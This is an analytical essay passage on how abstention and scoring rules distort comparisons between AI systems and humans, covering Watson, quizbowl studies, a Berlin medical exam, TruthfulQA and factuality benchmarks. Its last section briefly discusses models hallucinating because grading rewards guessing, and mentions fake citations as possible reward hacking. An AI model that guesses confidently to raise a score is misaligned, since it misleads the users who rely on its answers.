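That comparison is unfair to Jennings. IBM measured Watson's curve on old clues with nobody to race against, so its coverage includes every clue it chose to answer. A contestant's coverage includes only the clues he or she wanted to answer and was quick enough to get. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and Tesauro and colleagues note that in the game records "a failure to buzz is indistinguishable from losing the buzz".

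The effect is large even when no contestant is faster than the others. Suppose three equally quick contestants each try to answer 61% of the clues, independently. At least one of them will buzz on 94% of the clues, so each will get the first chance on about 31%. Someone looking only at the record would conclude that each contestant tried to answer about half as many clues as they did.

Tesauro and colleagues tried to estimate the real rate of attempts because they needed realistic simulated opponents for Watson to practice against. They counted how often each of seven outcomes, defined by who buzzed and who was right, occurred in about 3,000 episodes with more than 150,000 ordinary clues. They then simulated games with many combinations of attempt rate and precision, and kept the combination that best reproduced those counts. They made separate models for average contestants, "champions"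 (based on the 100 players with the most wins) and "grand champions" (the top ten).

| | Clues attempted | Precision | Attempted and right | Daily Doubles right | Final Jeopardy right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contestants | 61% | 87% | 53% | 64% | 50% |
| Champions | 80% | 89% | 71% | 75% | 60% |
| Grand champions | 85.5% | 91.5% | 78% | 80.5% | 66% |

The third column is the product of the first two and is the fairer comparison with Watson's 60%. By that measure, Watson in 2010 could answer a larger share of questions correctly than an average contestant, but clearly a smaller share than a champion. Correcting for lost buzzer races raises the best players' overall accuracy by about 20 points and reverses their comparison with Watson. Watson improved further before the televised match.

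The corrected numbers still depend on a model that assumes all human players are equally quick on the buzzer. If champions are quicker, the model may count some of their speed as willingness to answer. The show has since begun to publish the missing data. The Big Lead's *'Jeopardy!' Is Now Releasing Daily Box Scores* gives the figures for a game won by the champion Amy Schneider. She tried to buzz 46 times, got in 32 times and was right 30 times. Her two opponents tried 57 times between them and got in 19 times.

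If the players finished both boards, there were 57 ordinary clues, so Schneider attempted 81% of them, very close to the model's figure for champions. The older records would have shown only 56%. She won the buzz on 70% of the clues she attempted, compared with the roughly 58% expected if all three players had been equally quick and had buzzed independently. One game isn't enough to be sure, but it suggests that the model is about right on attempts and wrong to assume equal speed.

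Contestants have to answer Daily Doubles, so their results on these clues show roughly how much the right to abstain raises their accuracy. Average contestants correctly answer 87% of the clues they choose to answer, but only 64% of Daily Doubles. Jennings got 83% of his Daily Doubles right (133 out of 160), according to The Jeopardy! Fan's *Ken Jennings’ Final Statistics*, compared with his usual 92%. Part of the drop is probably because Daily Doubles are harder, since the producers tend to hide them among the higher-value clues.

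A second model in the same study supports a similar estimate. To work out when people should buzz, Tesauro and colleagues modelled average contestants as having a spread of confidence levels and a fixed buzzing threshold of 57%. If that confidence is accurate, contestants forced to answer everything would get 63% of all clues right. The clues they choose to answer and get right make up 53% of the total, so they would have to get about a quarter of the skipped clues right. The model has three adjustable numbers and only two observed figures to match, so other spreads would fit as well. Counting every skipped clue as wrong would be too harsh, but assuming contestants would get 87% of them right would be far too generous.

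### GRACE

Language models can also play quizbowl, in which a moderator reads out a series of clues that all point to the same answer. The early clues are obscure and the last one is fairly easy. Players can interrupt whenever they think they know the answer, so a player who stays silent has usually decided to wait for more information rather than give up.

Experienced writers produced 243 such questions for *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), which used them in 93 matches involving 17 human teams and three language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the small open model Mistral 7B. Human teams played a model in 55 matches and each other in 38. The first team to buzz stopped the reading and had to answer. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5, after which the moderator read on for the other team. If there were no opponent, it would be worth buzzing whenever a team's confidence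 in its answer was above one in three.

A preset rule determined when each model buzzed, so the models did not really decide during a match. Sung and colleagues asked each model in advance for its best guess after every clue, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. The model buzzed at the first clue where this confidence passed a fixed threshold. They used data from an earlier quizbowl event between experts and ChatGPT to choose thresholds that gave a model the best chance of answering correctly before an average player. The threshold works out at a probability of about 97% for the GPT models and about 95% for Mistral.

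Unlike those earlier questions, the GRACE questions were written to defeat AI. The writers could see guesses from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, as they typed. Their instructions were to keep it wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, and encouraged clues that made it confidently wrong. A threshold that works on ordinary questions will allow too many wrong answers on questions like these. People could become more cautious as they noticed the trick clues, but the models' thresholds stayed the same.

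A team that doesn't buzz may not know the answer or may just be careful, so Sung and colleagues also measured accuracy separately. Fifteen players each worked through 35 to 40 questions outside the tournament. After every clue, they wrote down their best guess, even if unsure, and said whether they would have buzzed. This method avoids the problem with the *Jeopardy!* records because it collects answers even from people who would have stayed silent or lost the race to buzz. However, it is slow, and one player called the work "remarkably hard". The points system also rewarded early buzzes more than the tournament did.

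The two GPT models were more accurate than the weaker three-quarters of these players for most of each question, but most of those players were better at buzzing when right and holding back when wrong. For most of the questions, people who had the right answer buzzed more than half the time, while models with the right answer buzzed less than 45% of the time. In the live matches, GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers much more often than the human teams did. One player said that the models "obviously knew a lot" but judged their own knowledge badly.

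These results are good evidence that the models' confidence was a poor guide on these questions, but weaker evidence about their confidence in general, because the question writers had deliberately looked for confident errors. The comparison with people also depends on which people and which measure one chooses. The best quarter of human teams' rate of correct buzzes peaked at more than twice the best model's, but many teams did worse than that. When Sung and colleagues compared the ratio of right to wrong buzzes by subject, GPT-4o was slightly ahead of the people in every category.

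### What CalScore measures

GRACE also introduced a score for a model's confidence that takes human performance into account. For each question,

CalScore = 1 − r(E_t[(1 − h_t) × g_t × c_t]).

Here t is the number of clues read so far, and E_t is the average over all the points at which the model made a guess. The term g_t is 1 if the guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, c_t is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, and h_t is the fraction of human teams' buzzes up to that point that were correct. The function r rescales the average to lie between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better.

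For example, a wrong guess with 90% confidence contributes −0.72 to the average when h_t is 0.2, but only −0.18 when h_t is 0.8. The idea is that a confident error does the most harm when people don't know the answer either and so can't correct it. When the models stated their confidence in words, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.588, and Mistral the worst, 0.881.

Sung and colleagues describe 1 − h_t as the share of people who have not yet answered correctly, but as defined, h_t is in effect the people's selective accuracy up to a given clue, which ignores everyone who is still waiting. If only one team has buzzed so far and was right, h_t is 1 and the model's guess at that point has zero weight, even though every other team may still not know the answer.

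The score also doesn't reward accurate confidence. If a guess has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence c, its expected contribution is proportional to c(2p − 1). A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence gets −0.08, while one that reports zero confidence gets 0. When p is above one half, the best report is 100%. A model could therefore improve its CalScore by reporting only 0% or 100% confidence, even though this would make it poorly calibrated. People also have no CalScore, so the claim that they were better calibrated rests on the buzzing data.

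### Newer contests

The models in GRACE are long out of date. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a later tournament study by an overlapping group of researchers, used somewhat newer ones, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though these too are now old. Over 24 games, 23 experienced players competed in mixed teams with 16 AI agents. People and agents could both buzz, under the same 10-point reward and 5-point penalty. People were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes, and agents on 29.4% of theirs.

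However, the people had more control over abstention than the agents did, because they could mute an AI teammate and stop it from buzzing for the rest of the game. They did this mostly when an agent had recently been inaccurate, and more often on topics that were difficult for agents. Mistakes that the muted agents would have made were not counted, so the agents' 29.4% error rate probably understates how often they would have been wrong. Eight of the nine teams scored more points per game by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on.

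The agents did better than the people in another part of the game. A team that won a buzzer question then got a three-part bonus question, which it could answer without racing its opponents. The people agreed on an answer before seeing their two agents' suggestions. This first answer was right 42.8% of the time, counting blanks as errors, while an agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. In about half of all cases, the people had no first answer or were not confident in it. First answers earned no points, so the teams had little reason to guess, and some of the agents' 17-point lead may come from the people's abstentions. The bonus and buzzer questions were also different, so this result doesn't contradict the buzzer result.

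A strict confidence threshold means little if the system's confidence is unreliable, as a contest among AI systems showed in July 2026. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes the winning entry, which ran on a small GPT-4.1 model. The penalty was again half the reward, so buzzing was worthwhile above 33% confidence, but Das and Provath let the system buzz only when its reported confidence was at least 90%. It still buzzed on 94.2% of questions, and only 72.5% of those answers were right.

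### Speed and attitude to risk

In a quiz contest, both sides know the penalty for a wrong answer and may stay silent, which avoids the unfairness of telling only one side to attempt every question. But the final score also depends on speed, which mattered a great deal in Watson's case. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two human opponents all tried to buzz, Watson got in first about 80% of the time against average contestants, 73% against champions and 70% against grand champions. If all three players were equally quick, each would get in first a third of the time.

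As a rough calculation, suppose Watson attempts 70% of clues, as in the 2010 tests, and two grand champions each attempt 85.5%. If all three were equally quick, Watson would get the first chance to answer on about 27% of clues and each champion on about 36%. If Watson instead buzzes first on 70% of the clues that it and at least one champion both attempt, it gets about 49% and each champion about 25%. Speed alone moves Watson from last place to first in the number of clues answered.

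In the fall of 2010, Watson won 39 of 55 practice games (71%) against players who had reached the late rounds of *Jeopardy!*'s annual tournament for champions. That win rate is a fair measure of how well Watson played the game, but the table of modelled attempts suggests that it would overstate how Watson compared with those players on an untimed written test. By one estimate from Tesauro and colleagues, better strategy for betting, choosing clues and late-game buzzing also raised Watson's chance of winning a match from 50% to 70%.

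Players with equal knowledge can also differ in their attitudes to risk. When IBM's researchers told former contestants about Watson's 50% threshold, many were surprised that it was so low, and some objected strongly. They felt instinctively that an even chance of being wrong was not worth taking. In the simulations, however, the best threshold early in a game was a little below 50%, because staying silent gives opponents a chance to score.

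The reasoning is short. Let G be the increase in a player's chance of winning the game after a right answer, and assume that a wrong answer costs the same amount. Let N be the change if the player stays silent and the others play the clue, which is negative when the others are good. A wrong answer also lets the others play, so it costs roughly G and adds N. With confidence c, buzzing is better than silence if

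cG + (1 − c)(N − G) > N, or c > G/(2G − N).

If staying silent made no difference, N would be zero and the threshold would be 50%. For a $1,000 clue in the first round, Tesauro and colleagues estimated G at 3.25 percentage points and N at −0.96, which gives a threshold of about 44%. The best threshold rises to about 67% after an opponent answers wrongly, because a clue that one good player gets wrong is likely to be hard for the others too.

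Human contestants seem to be more cautious than this. They also bet too little on Daily Doubles. On the last one of a game, they bet $2,870 on average, while the simulations favored $6,220. Caution lowers the number of clues a person answers and raises precision, so a timid expert and a bold one would appear in different places on IBM's plot even if they knew the same things.

The threshold also depends on the state of the game. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 before the last ordinary clue and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800. A right answer would have guaranteed the win and a wrong one would have left it no worse off than silence, so its best threshold was zero. With some other scores, its best policy was never to buzz, however confident it was. Inferring a player's knowledge from their silence therefore requires knowing the scores at the time, and neither IBM's plot nor the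 averages for champions adjust for them.

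## ChatGPT and medical students on an exam with a "don't know" option

Medical students who take the Berlin progress test know that they will lose points for a wrong answer. The test tracks how their knowledge grows over a degree. Students in every year sit the same exam, with questions at the level of a new graduate, so first-years can't be expected to know most of the answers. Every question includes a "don't know" option to discourage guessing.

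Friederichs, Friederichs and März (2023), in *ChatGPT in medical school*, gave ChatGPT all 400 questions from the two tests of the 2021–22 academic year. They pasted in each question in German, including the "don't know" option, and added no instructions. ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (now long obsolete), never chose "don't know". It got 65.5% of the 395 scorable questions right, while the students' averages ranged from 18.0% in the first year to 60.7% in the sixth. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had outperformed almost all students in years 1 to 3 and was comparable to students in the second half of the degree.

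These percentages are overall accuracy, so "don't know" counts as a wrong answer. The exam itself treats the two very differently.

### A first-year average below blind guessing

*Der Progress Test Medizin* (Osterberg, Kölbel and Brauns, 2006) describes how the exam works at the Charité, the Berlin university hospital that runs it. About 97% of questions have four or five options besides "don't know". A student's score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, so answering raises the expected score only when the student is more than 50% confident. The instructions are stricter, since students are supposed to mark an answer only when they are sure of it.

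The first-year average of 18.0% is below the 20% to 25% that random guessing gets on questions with four or five options, so a student guessing at random would have beaten the average first-year in the published comparison. Under the exam's scoring rule, random guessing on five-option questions scores about −60% (20% right minus 80% wrong), while a student who gets 18% right and leaves the rest blank scores +18%.

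Friederichs and colleagues don't report how often students chose "don't know", but other progress tests suggest that beginners choose it for most questions. *The don't know option in progress testing* (Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2015) reports a rate of 60% for first-year radiology trainees in the Netherlands, and cites a Canadian medical school where first-year students left about 80% of questions unanswered. Experienced doctors rarely abstain. In *Spontaneously retrievable knowledge of German general practitioners depending on time since graduation* (Zupanic, Kreuer and colleagues, 2020), 161 practicing doctors were given 60 questions from the Berlin test and averaged 50.0 right and 6.5 wrong, which leaves 3.5 unanswered.

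The Medical University of Innsbruck's instructions for the online version of the test, *Der PTM wird ab Feber 2019 online durchgeführt*, tell students to mark answers they are unsure of as "guessed". If the published averages counted correct guesses, students would already have some of the missing credit. But an average below chance suggests that most correct guesses were not counted.

### Recounting the gap

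Without the number of "don't know" answers, worst-case bounds are useless, since the first-years could have scored anything from 18% to 100% had they answered every question. Even if they left 60% of questions blank, the range would be 18% to 78%, which includes ChatGPT's score. But in that case, matching ChatGPT would have required getting 79% of the skipped questions right, which is implausible because they got only 45% (18 out of 40) of the ones they chose to answer.

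Crediting students for blind guesses on the questions they left blank gives a more useful limit. The credit is largest if a student made no mistakes, so that every question not answered correctly was left blank. The third column of the table shows the average with that maximum credit, assuming four options per question. The last column shows how many questions students would have to have left blank to match ChatGPT under the exam's own rule, which gives ChatGPT about 31% (65.5% right minus 34.5% wrong).

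| Year | Right answers | Highest possible average with guessing credit | Blanks needed to match ChatGPT on the exam's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 38.5% | Cannot match |
| 2 | 26.9% | 45.2% | Cannot match |
| 3 | 37.1% | 52.8% | 57% |
| 4 | 45.9% | 59.4% | 39% |
| 5 | 52.7% | 64.5% | 26% |
| 6 | 60.7% | 70.5% | 10% |

ChatGPT outscores the average first- and second-year student under both methods. It almost certainly outscores the average third-year under both too, because third-years would have had to leave 57% of questions blank and get only 6% wrong to match it under the exam's rule. However, "almost all" is a little too strong for third-years. If scores follow a bell curve, about 3% of them got more questions right than ChatGPT, and with the maximum guessing credit the figure would be about 14%.

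ChatGPT's lead over the fifth-years is much less secure. Credit for blind guesses can't quite erase it, but scoring by the exam's own rule might. The Dutch radiology trainees got about 52% of questions right, much like the fifth-years, and left 26% to 30% blank. If the fifth-years had left the same share blank, they would have matched or beaten ChatGPT. But *An exploratory study into the impact and acceptability* of a Dutch progress test for trainee gynecologists found that wrong answers stayed at 25% to 30% throughout training. At that rate, the fifth-years would have left at most 22% blank and finished slightly behind.

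ChatGPT's five-point lead over sixth-year students could easily disappear. The students would match ChatGPT under the exam's scoring rule if they left a tenth of the questions blank, or with guessing credit if they left about a fifth blank. The cautious part of the published conclusion, that ChatGPT was comparable to students in the later years, is therefore better supported than the ranking of the averages.

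The exam's scoring rule is also slightly unfair to ChatGPT, because nobody told it about the penalty. It might have abstained if warned, although the models that Mohamadi and colleagues warned about penalties hardly ever did.

### Excluded replies and unmotivated students

The five replies that Friederichs and colleagues excluded were either impossible to interpret or named several options including the right one. ChatGPT would score about 65% if all five were counted as wrong and about 66% if all five were counted as right, so excluding them makes little difference to its score.

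The students' effort could matter more. The Berlin test doesn't count toward their degree, and they generally don't prepare for it. *Institutional strategies related to test-taking behavior in low stakes assessment* (Schüttpelz-Brauns, Hecht and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 108,140 sittings at nine medical schools. It classed a sitting as non-serious if the student finished within 15 minutes, left everything blank, chose "don't know" throughout or gave an implausible pattern of answers. The share of non-serious sittings ranged from 1% to 26% between schools, with a median of 13%. It was under 1% where students with poor results had to discuss them with a mentor.

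The sixth-years' average probably doesn't include many blank papers, because they take the test voluntarily and, according to Osterberg and colleagues, the Charité removes non-serious students before calculating averages. If 13% of the sixth-years had handed in blank papers and been counted, the others would have averaged 70%, well ahead of ChatGPT. Removing non-serious students doesn't exclude those who make only a moderate effort, though, so the published averages may understate what students could do in an exam that mattered.

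Low stakes can also make people abstain less. In the study by Zupanic and colleagues, 22% of the doctors never chose "don't know", and the researchers suspect that they answered more boldly than they would have with real patients.

### What a skipped question is worth

Whether guessing credit is fair depends on how students would do on the questions they skip. The best evidence on this comes from a Dutch study by Ravesloot and colleagues, who split a 200-question true-or-false test for radiology trainees into two halves. They randomly divided 337 trainees into two groups and gave each group a "don't know" option on a different half. Each half was therefore taken by trainees who could abstain and by similar trainees who could not.

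The published averages can be used to estimate what share of the skipped questions trainees would have got right. On one half of the exam, trainees with the "don't know" option got about 52.6% right and left 26.4% blank, while those who had to answer everything got 65.4% right. The first group would have made up the 12.8-point difference by getting 49% of its skipped questions right. The same calculation for the other half gives 51%. Guessing on true-or-false questions gets 50% right on average, so giving half credit for each blank would have almost exactly predicted the scores of trainees who had to answer everything. Counting blanks as wrong would have understated those scores by 13 to 15 points.

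Ravesloot and colleagues also examined why some trainees scored higher than others on the half of the exam with the "don't know" option. Differences in knowledge, measured by the half without the option, explained 27% of the variation in scores after allowing for training length, gender and which half each trainee took. How often trainees chose "don't know" explained another 8%. Among trainees with equal measured knowledge, those who chose it more often scored lower, which Ravesloot and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. Women chose it about 3 percentage points more often than comparable men but used it better, and overall neither gender had an advantage.

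The 8% probably overstates the effect of risk aversion. The half without the option measured knowledge fairly unreliably, so the number of "don't know" answers may reflect differences in knowledge that this half missed. And if the trainees would on average have done no better than chance on the questions they skipped, skipping them lowered their scores little, because the scoring rule gives blind guesses an average of zero.

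A larger study gives stronger evidence that students can know something about the questions they leave blank. In 2022 Dutch medical schools replaced their progress test with an adaptive one, which chooses each question based on the student's previous answers and has no "don't know" option. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) followed 5,914 students from the old test to the new one. Among students with equal scores on the old test, those who had left more questions blank did better on the new one. In the first year, each additional standard deviation in blanks was associated with a new test score 0.47 standard deviations higher. This figure fell steadily to 0.22 in the fifth year.

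The old Dutch test used the classical correction for guessing, which ranks students in the same order as guessing credit. If students could only have guessed blindly on the questions they skipped, those with equal old scores should have done equally well later. The students who skipped more evidently knew more than their scores showed, especially early in the degree. Confidence, caution and test strategy could all explain this, and van Wijk and colleagues had no personality data to tell them apart.

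The researchers also found that the effect mostly reversed within subgroups of fifth-years. One group of 236 students who seldom abstained scored above average on the old test and below average on the new one, perhaps because they had learned to use the old scoring rule to their advantage. This finding is less certain because the researchers sorted students into subgroups partly by the later scores they were trying to explain.

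The Berlin penalty is harsher than the Dutch one on questions with more than two options. A Berlin student who has narrowed five options to three should still skip the question, although a guess would be right a third of the time. Guessing credit of 20% to 25% is therefore probably too low for Berlin students. If they accurately judge their chances and skip only when those are below 50%, a skipped question is worth between that credit and half the credit for a right answer.

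There are good reasons to keep the option in student exams. Tio, Schutte and colleagues (2016), in *The progress test of medicine*, argue that future doctors should learn that they can't know everything. Random guesses also add noise to scores. In the radiology study, the average reliability of scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74 with the option and 0.62 without it. However, in an experiment with 298 students, Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, found that reliability was higher without the option (0.80 and 0.82 on two tests) than with it (0.73 and 0.77). Their questions were mostly multiple choice, where lucky guesses are rarer than on true-or-false questions, and they used a different statistical model.

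The argument about noise matters little for comparisons with AI. Random guesses make it harder to rank individual students, but they largely cancel out in an average over thousands. Averaging doesn't remove the bias from unequal willingness to answer, so a baseline meant to measure knowledge is better without a "don't know" option.

### Later models on the same exam

With newer models, the choice of scoring rule hardly matters on this exam. In early 2025, Meyer, Karay and colleagues tested three models on the 200 questions of the October 2024 Berlin test (*Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, 2025). DeepSeek-R1 got 96% right, Gemini 2.0 Flash 94% and OpenAI's o3-mini 92.5%. Students from all years averaged 35%.

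That 35% again counts "don't know" as wrong, but even the maximum guessing credit would raise it only to about 51%. To match the weakest of the three models, students would also have had to get right 88% of the questions they missed or marked "don't know". Graduates would be a harder comparison for the models than an average that includes first-years, but a score of 96% leaves little room for anyone to do better. Stronger models have since replaced all three. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over five newly certified radiologists, described earlier, is similar evidence from a specialist exam.

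Meyer and colleagues left ChatGPT's web browsing on, and the questions had been published months before. ChatGPT may therefore have got some answers right by looking up the exam, which the students could not do.

### When people can ask an AI

The students in the 2023 comparison had taken their tests before ChatGPT existed. People tested as a baseline today may be able to consult an AI, openly or not, which changes how often they abstain. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro report five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants typed answers to six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model in the study nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it would not be sensible.

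In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for an AI answer, which was always wrong, declined 3%. In another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the rate fell from 35% to 1%. Small payments for right answers and equal fines for wrong ones made people more careful, but those with automatic advice still declined only 7% of the questions, compared with 39% for those without it.

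Across the experiments without payments, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. People answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would have given on their own. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that asked about it.

A baseline with AI access will therefore have few blanks, but many of the answers may be the AI's, so almost complete coverage may not solve the problem of missing answers. Suppose a first-year student on the Berlin test answers 40% of the questions alone, getting 18% of the total right, and copies ChatGPT's answers to the rest. If ChatGPT does as well on those questions as it did overall, the student's score rises from 18% to about 57%. ChatGPT's lead shrinks from 48 points to 8, although the student knows no more than before. Bad advice lowers the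 baseline instead, as it did in the film experiments. In both cases, the people's score moves toward that of the AI they consult. If this is also the AI under test, the comparison is a poor measure of what people can do on their own.

Marcoccia and colleagues tested only bad advice on one kind of trivia, so it is unknown how far this applies when the advice is usually right. People without AI also abstained less in the experiment that asked for confidence ratings (17%) than in the first two (36% and 44%). Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that having to rate each answer encouraged guessing. If so, collecting confidence ratings to draw a risk-coverage curve for people may change how often they abstain.

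## Truthfulness and safety scores that count a refusal as a success

Some tests of AI systems give full marks for staying silent, which earned nothing in the quiz contests and the Berlin exam. The best-known is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), whose 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, invite popular misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a system that always replied "No comment" would score 100% for truthfulness.

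The human baseline was one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. That person answered truthfully 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the best model, OpenAI's now obsolete GPT-3. Lin and colleagues also judged whether each answer was informative, meaning that it helped with the question. The person's answers were both truthful and informative 87% of the time, and GPT-3's were 21% of the time. Requiring answers to be informative as well as truthful therefore widens the person's lead from 36 points to 66.

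| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 94% | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 58% | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| GPT-3, default prompt | 20% | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| UnifiedQA, smallest version | 58% | 8% | 50% | 42% |

The "truthful but uninformative" column covers refusals to comment, along with vague, circular and irrelevant replies. When GPT-3 gave an informative answer under the helpful prompt, it was right about 34% of the time, compared with 94% for the person.

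The two GPT-3 rows differ only in the text that came before each question. The default prompt was a short list of trivia questions with answers. For the helpful prompt, Lin and colleagues added an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Truthfulness nearly tripled, but more than nine-tenths of the gain came from extra replies that told the reader nothing useful. The instruction did help by cutting false answers by almost half, but the helpful prompt ranked fourth of the six that Lin and colleagues tried on GPT-3 by share of answers that were both truthful and informative, behind no prompt at all.

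The smallest version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model about 3,000 times smaller than GPT-3, was as truthful as GPT-3 at its best. The study also found that larger models were generally less truthful. The smallest GPT-3 model was truthful 37% of the time and the largest 20%. But in all four model families, the largest version gave more answers that were both truthful and informative than the smallest did. The informative answers from the smallest and largest GPT-3 models were truthful about equally often (20% and 19%). Abstention doesn't fully explain why larger models were less truthful, because they also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where a model can't decline to answer.

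Lin and colleagues defined truthfulness this way because they were worried about false statements that mislead people, and "no comment" misleads nobody. They also pointed out that researchers can't reliably tell whether a model "knows" an answer it has withheld, which makes it hard to mark a model down for withholding one. They warned that a truthful model could be useless, so they also measured informativeness. The definition becomes a problem when the truthfulness score is quoted alone, as it is in the paper's abstract.

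The human score also has weaknesses. With 250 questions, the random choice of questions could shift it by about three points either way, but with only one participant, there is no way to estimate how much people differ. Lin and colleagues suspect that about a third of the person's "false" answers were really disagreements with the answer key. Unlike GPT-3, the person could search the internet.

Letting a model but not people skip questions can also favor the model on ordinary questions. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), human raters judged the answers of GopherCite, a DeepMind model that quotes web pages as evidence. On one set of questions, 80% of its answers were good. When it declined the nearly one-third of questions it was least sure of, 90% of its remaining answers were good, a higher share than for people who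 had answered every question. But if it declined 30 questions out of 100, it gave about 63 good answers instead of 80. The people's share would presumably have risen too if they could have skipped the questions they were least sure of.

### Right, wrong and not attempted

Newer factuality tests sort replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a reader can tell wrong answers from unanswered questions. One of the most widely used is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave it to two small OpenAI models twice, once without mentioning abstention and once telling them never to abstain.

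| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The older o4-mini leads GPT-5-mini on overall accuracy without an instruction, but GPT-5-mini leads when both models have to answer. GPT-5-mini would also lead without an instruction if the scoring deducted even a tenth as many points for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one.

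When GPT-5-mini had to answer, the share of questions it attempted rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about 9% of the previously skipped questions right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. Counting its abstentions as wrong therefore only slightly understates what it knew. The Dutch radiology trainees, by contrast, would have got about half of their skipped true-or-false questions right.

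*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a harder test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis, ranks models by an index that is roughly right answers minus wrong ones. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which here means wrong answers divided by all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained. Other sources divide wrong answers by all questions. At launch, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%, which put them about ten points apart on the index.

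The most accurate model has repeatedly failed to lead this index. In November 2025, Grok 4 was the most accurate but Anthropic led the index (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first on accuracy, at 57%, but third on the index, with 20 points to 33 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the fall, it ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy, at 68%, but third on the index, with 46 points, behind Gemini 4 Carbon with 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Those scores imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon was not among the three most accurate entries, so it was right at most 66% of the time and wrong at most about 12%.

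The hallucination rate has the same flaw as TruthfulQA's first measure, since a model can score well by declining to answer. In another fall update, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that evidently declined nearly every question it could not answer correctly.

All of these results compare models with other models. A human baseline would probably depend even more on the scoring method, because most people know few obscure facts and are aware of how little they know. Suppose a person answers 10 out of 100 AA-Omniscience questions and gets 9 right. That person would score 8 on the index, higher than GPT-5's score of roughly −10 in 2025, but would be 30 points behind GPT-5 on accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 would beat the same person on both measures.

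### The argument that grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared language models to students who guess on a hard exam. The argument, which they developed further in the 2026 article, has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Any such model can double as a judge of whether a statement is valid, by accepting statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that

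error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgment rate) − V/E − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false. The misjudgment rate is how often it misclassifies statements in an even mix of valid ones and random errors. V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. A person's birthday follows no pattern and has 364 wrong answers, so a model can't judge a birthday it has never seen and will produce false ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

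Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Because these benchmarks give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than not answering. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still rank below a fair answer containing factual errors.

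Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA, this lowered the accuracy of all four leading models they tried, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 71% to 61%. When one point was deducted for each wrong answer, all four models' scores improved, and Gemini's rose from 43 to 52. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy would therefore reject a change that makes the model more reliable. The choice of score also affected how models ranked. Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points less accurate than GPT-5 (37% and 49%) but slightly ahead on right minus wrong answers (7 and 5), though they did not design the experiment to compare models.

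The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that benchmarks cause models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them experimentally. GPT-5-mini also fits the theory poorly, since OpenAI released it even though its abstentions gave it a lower accuracy score than an older model. But Mohamadi and colleagues changed how often a small model abstained by changing the penalty in its training, so rewards can influence whether a model guesses.

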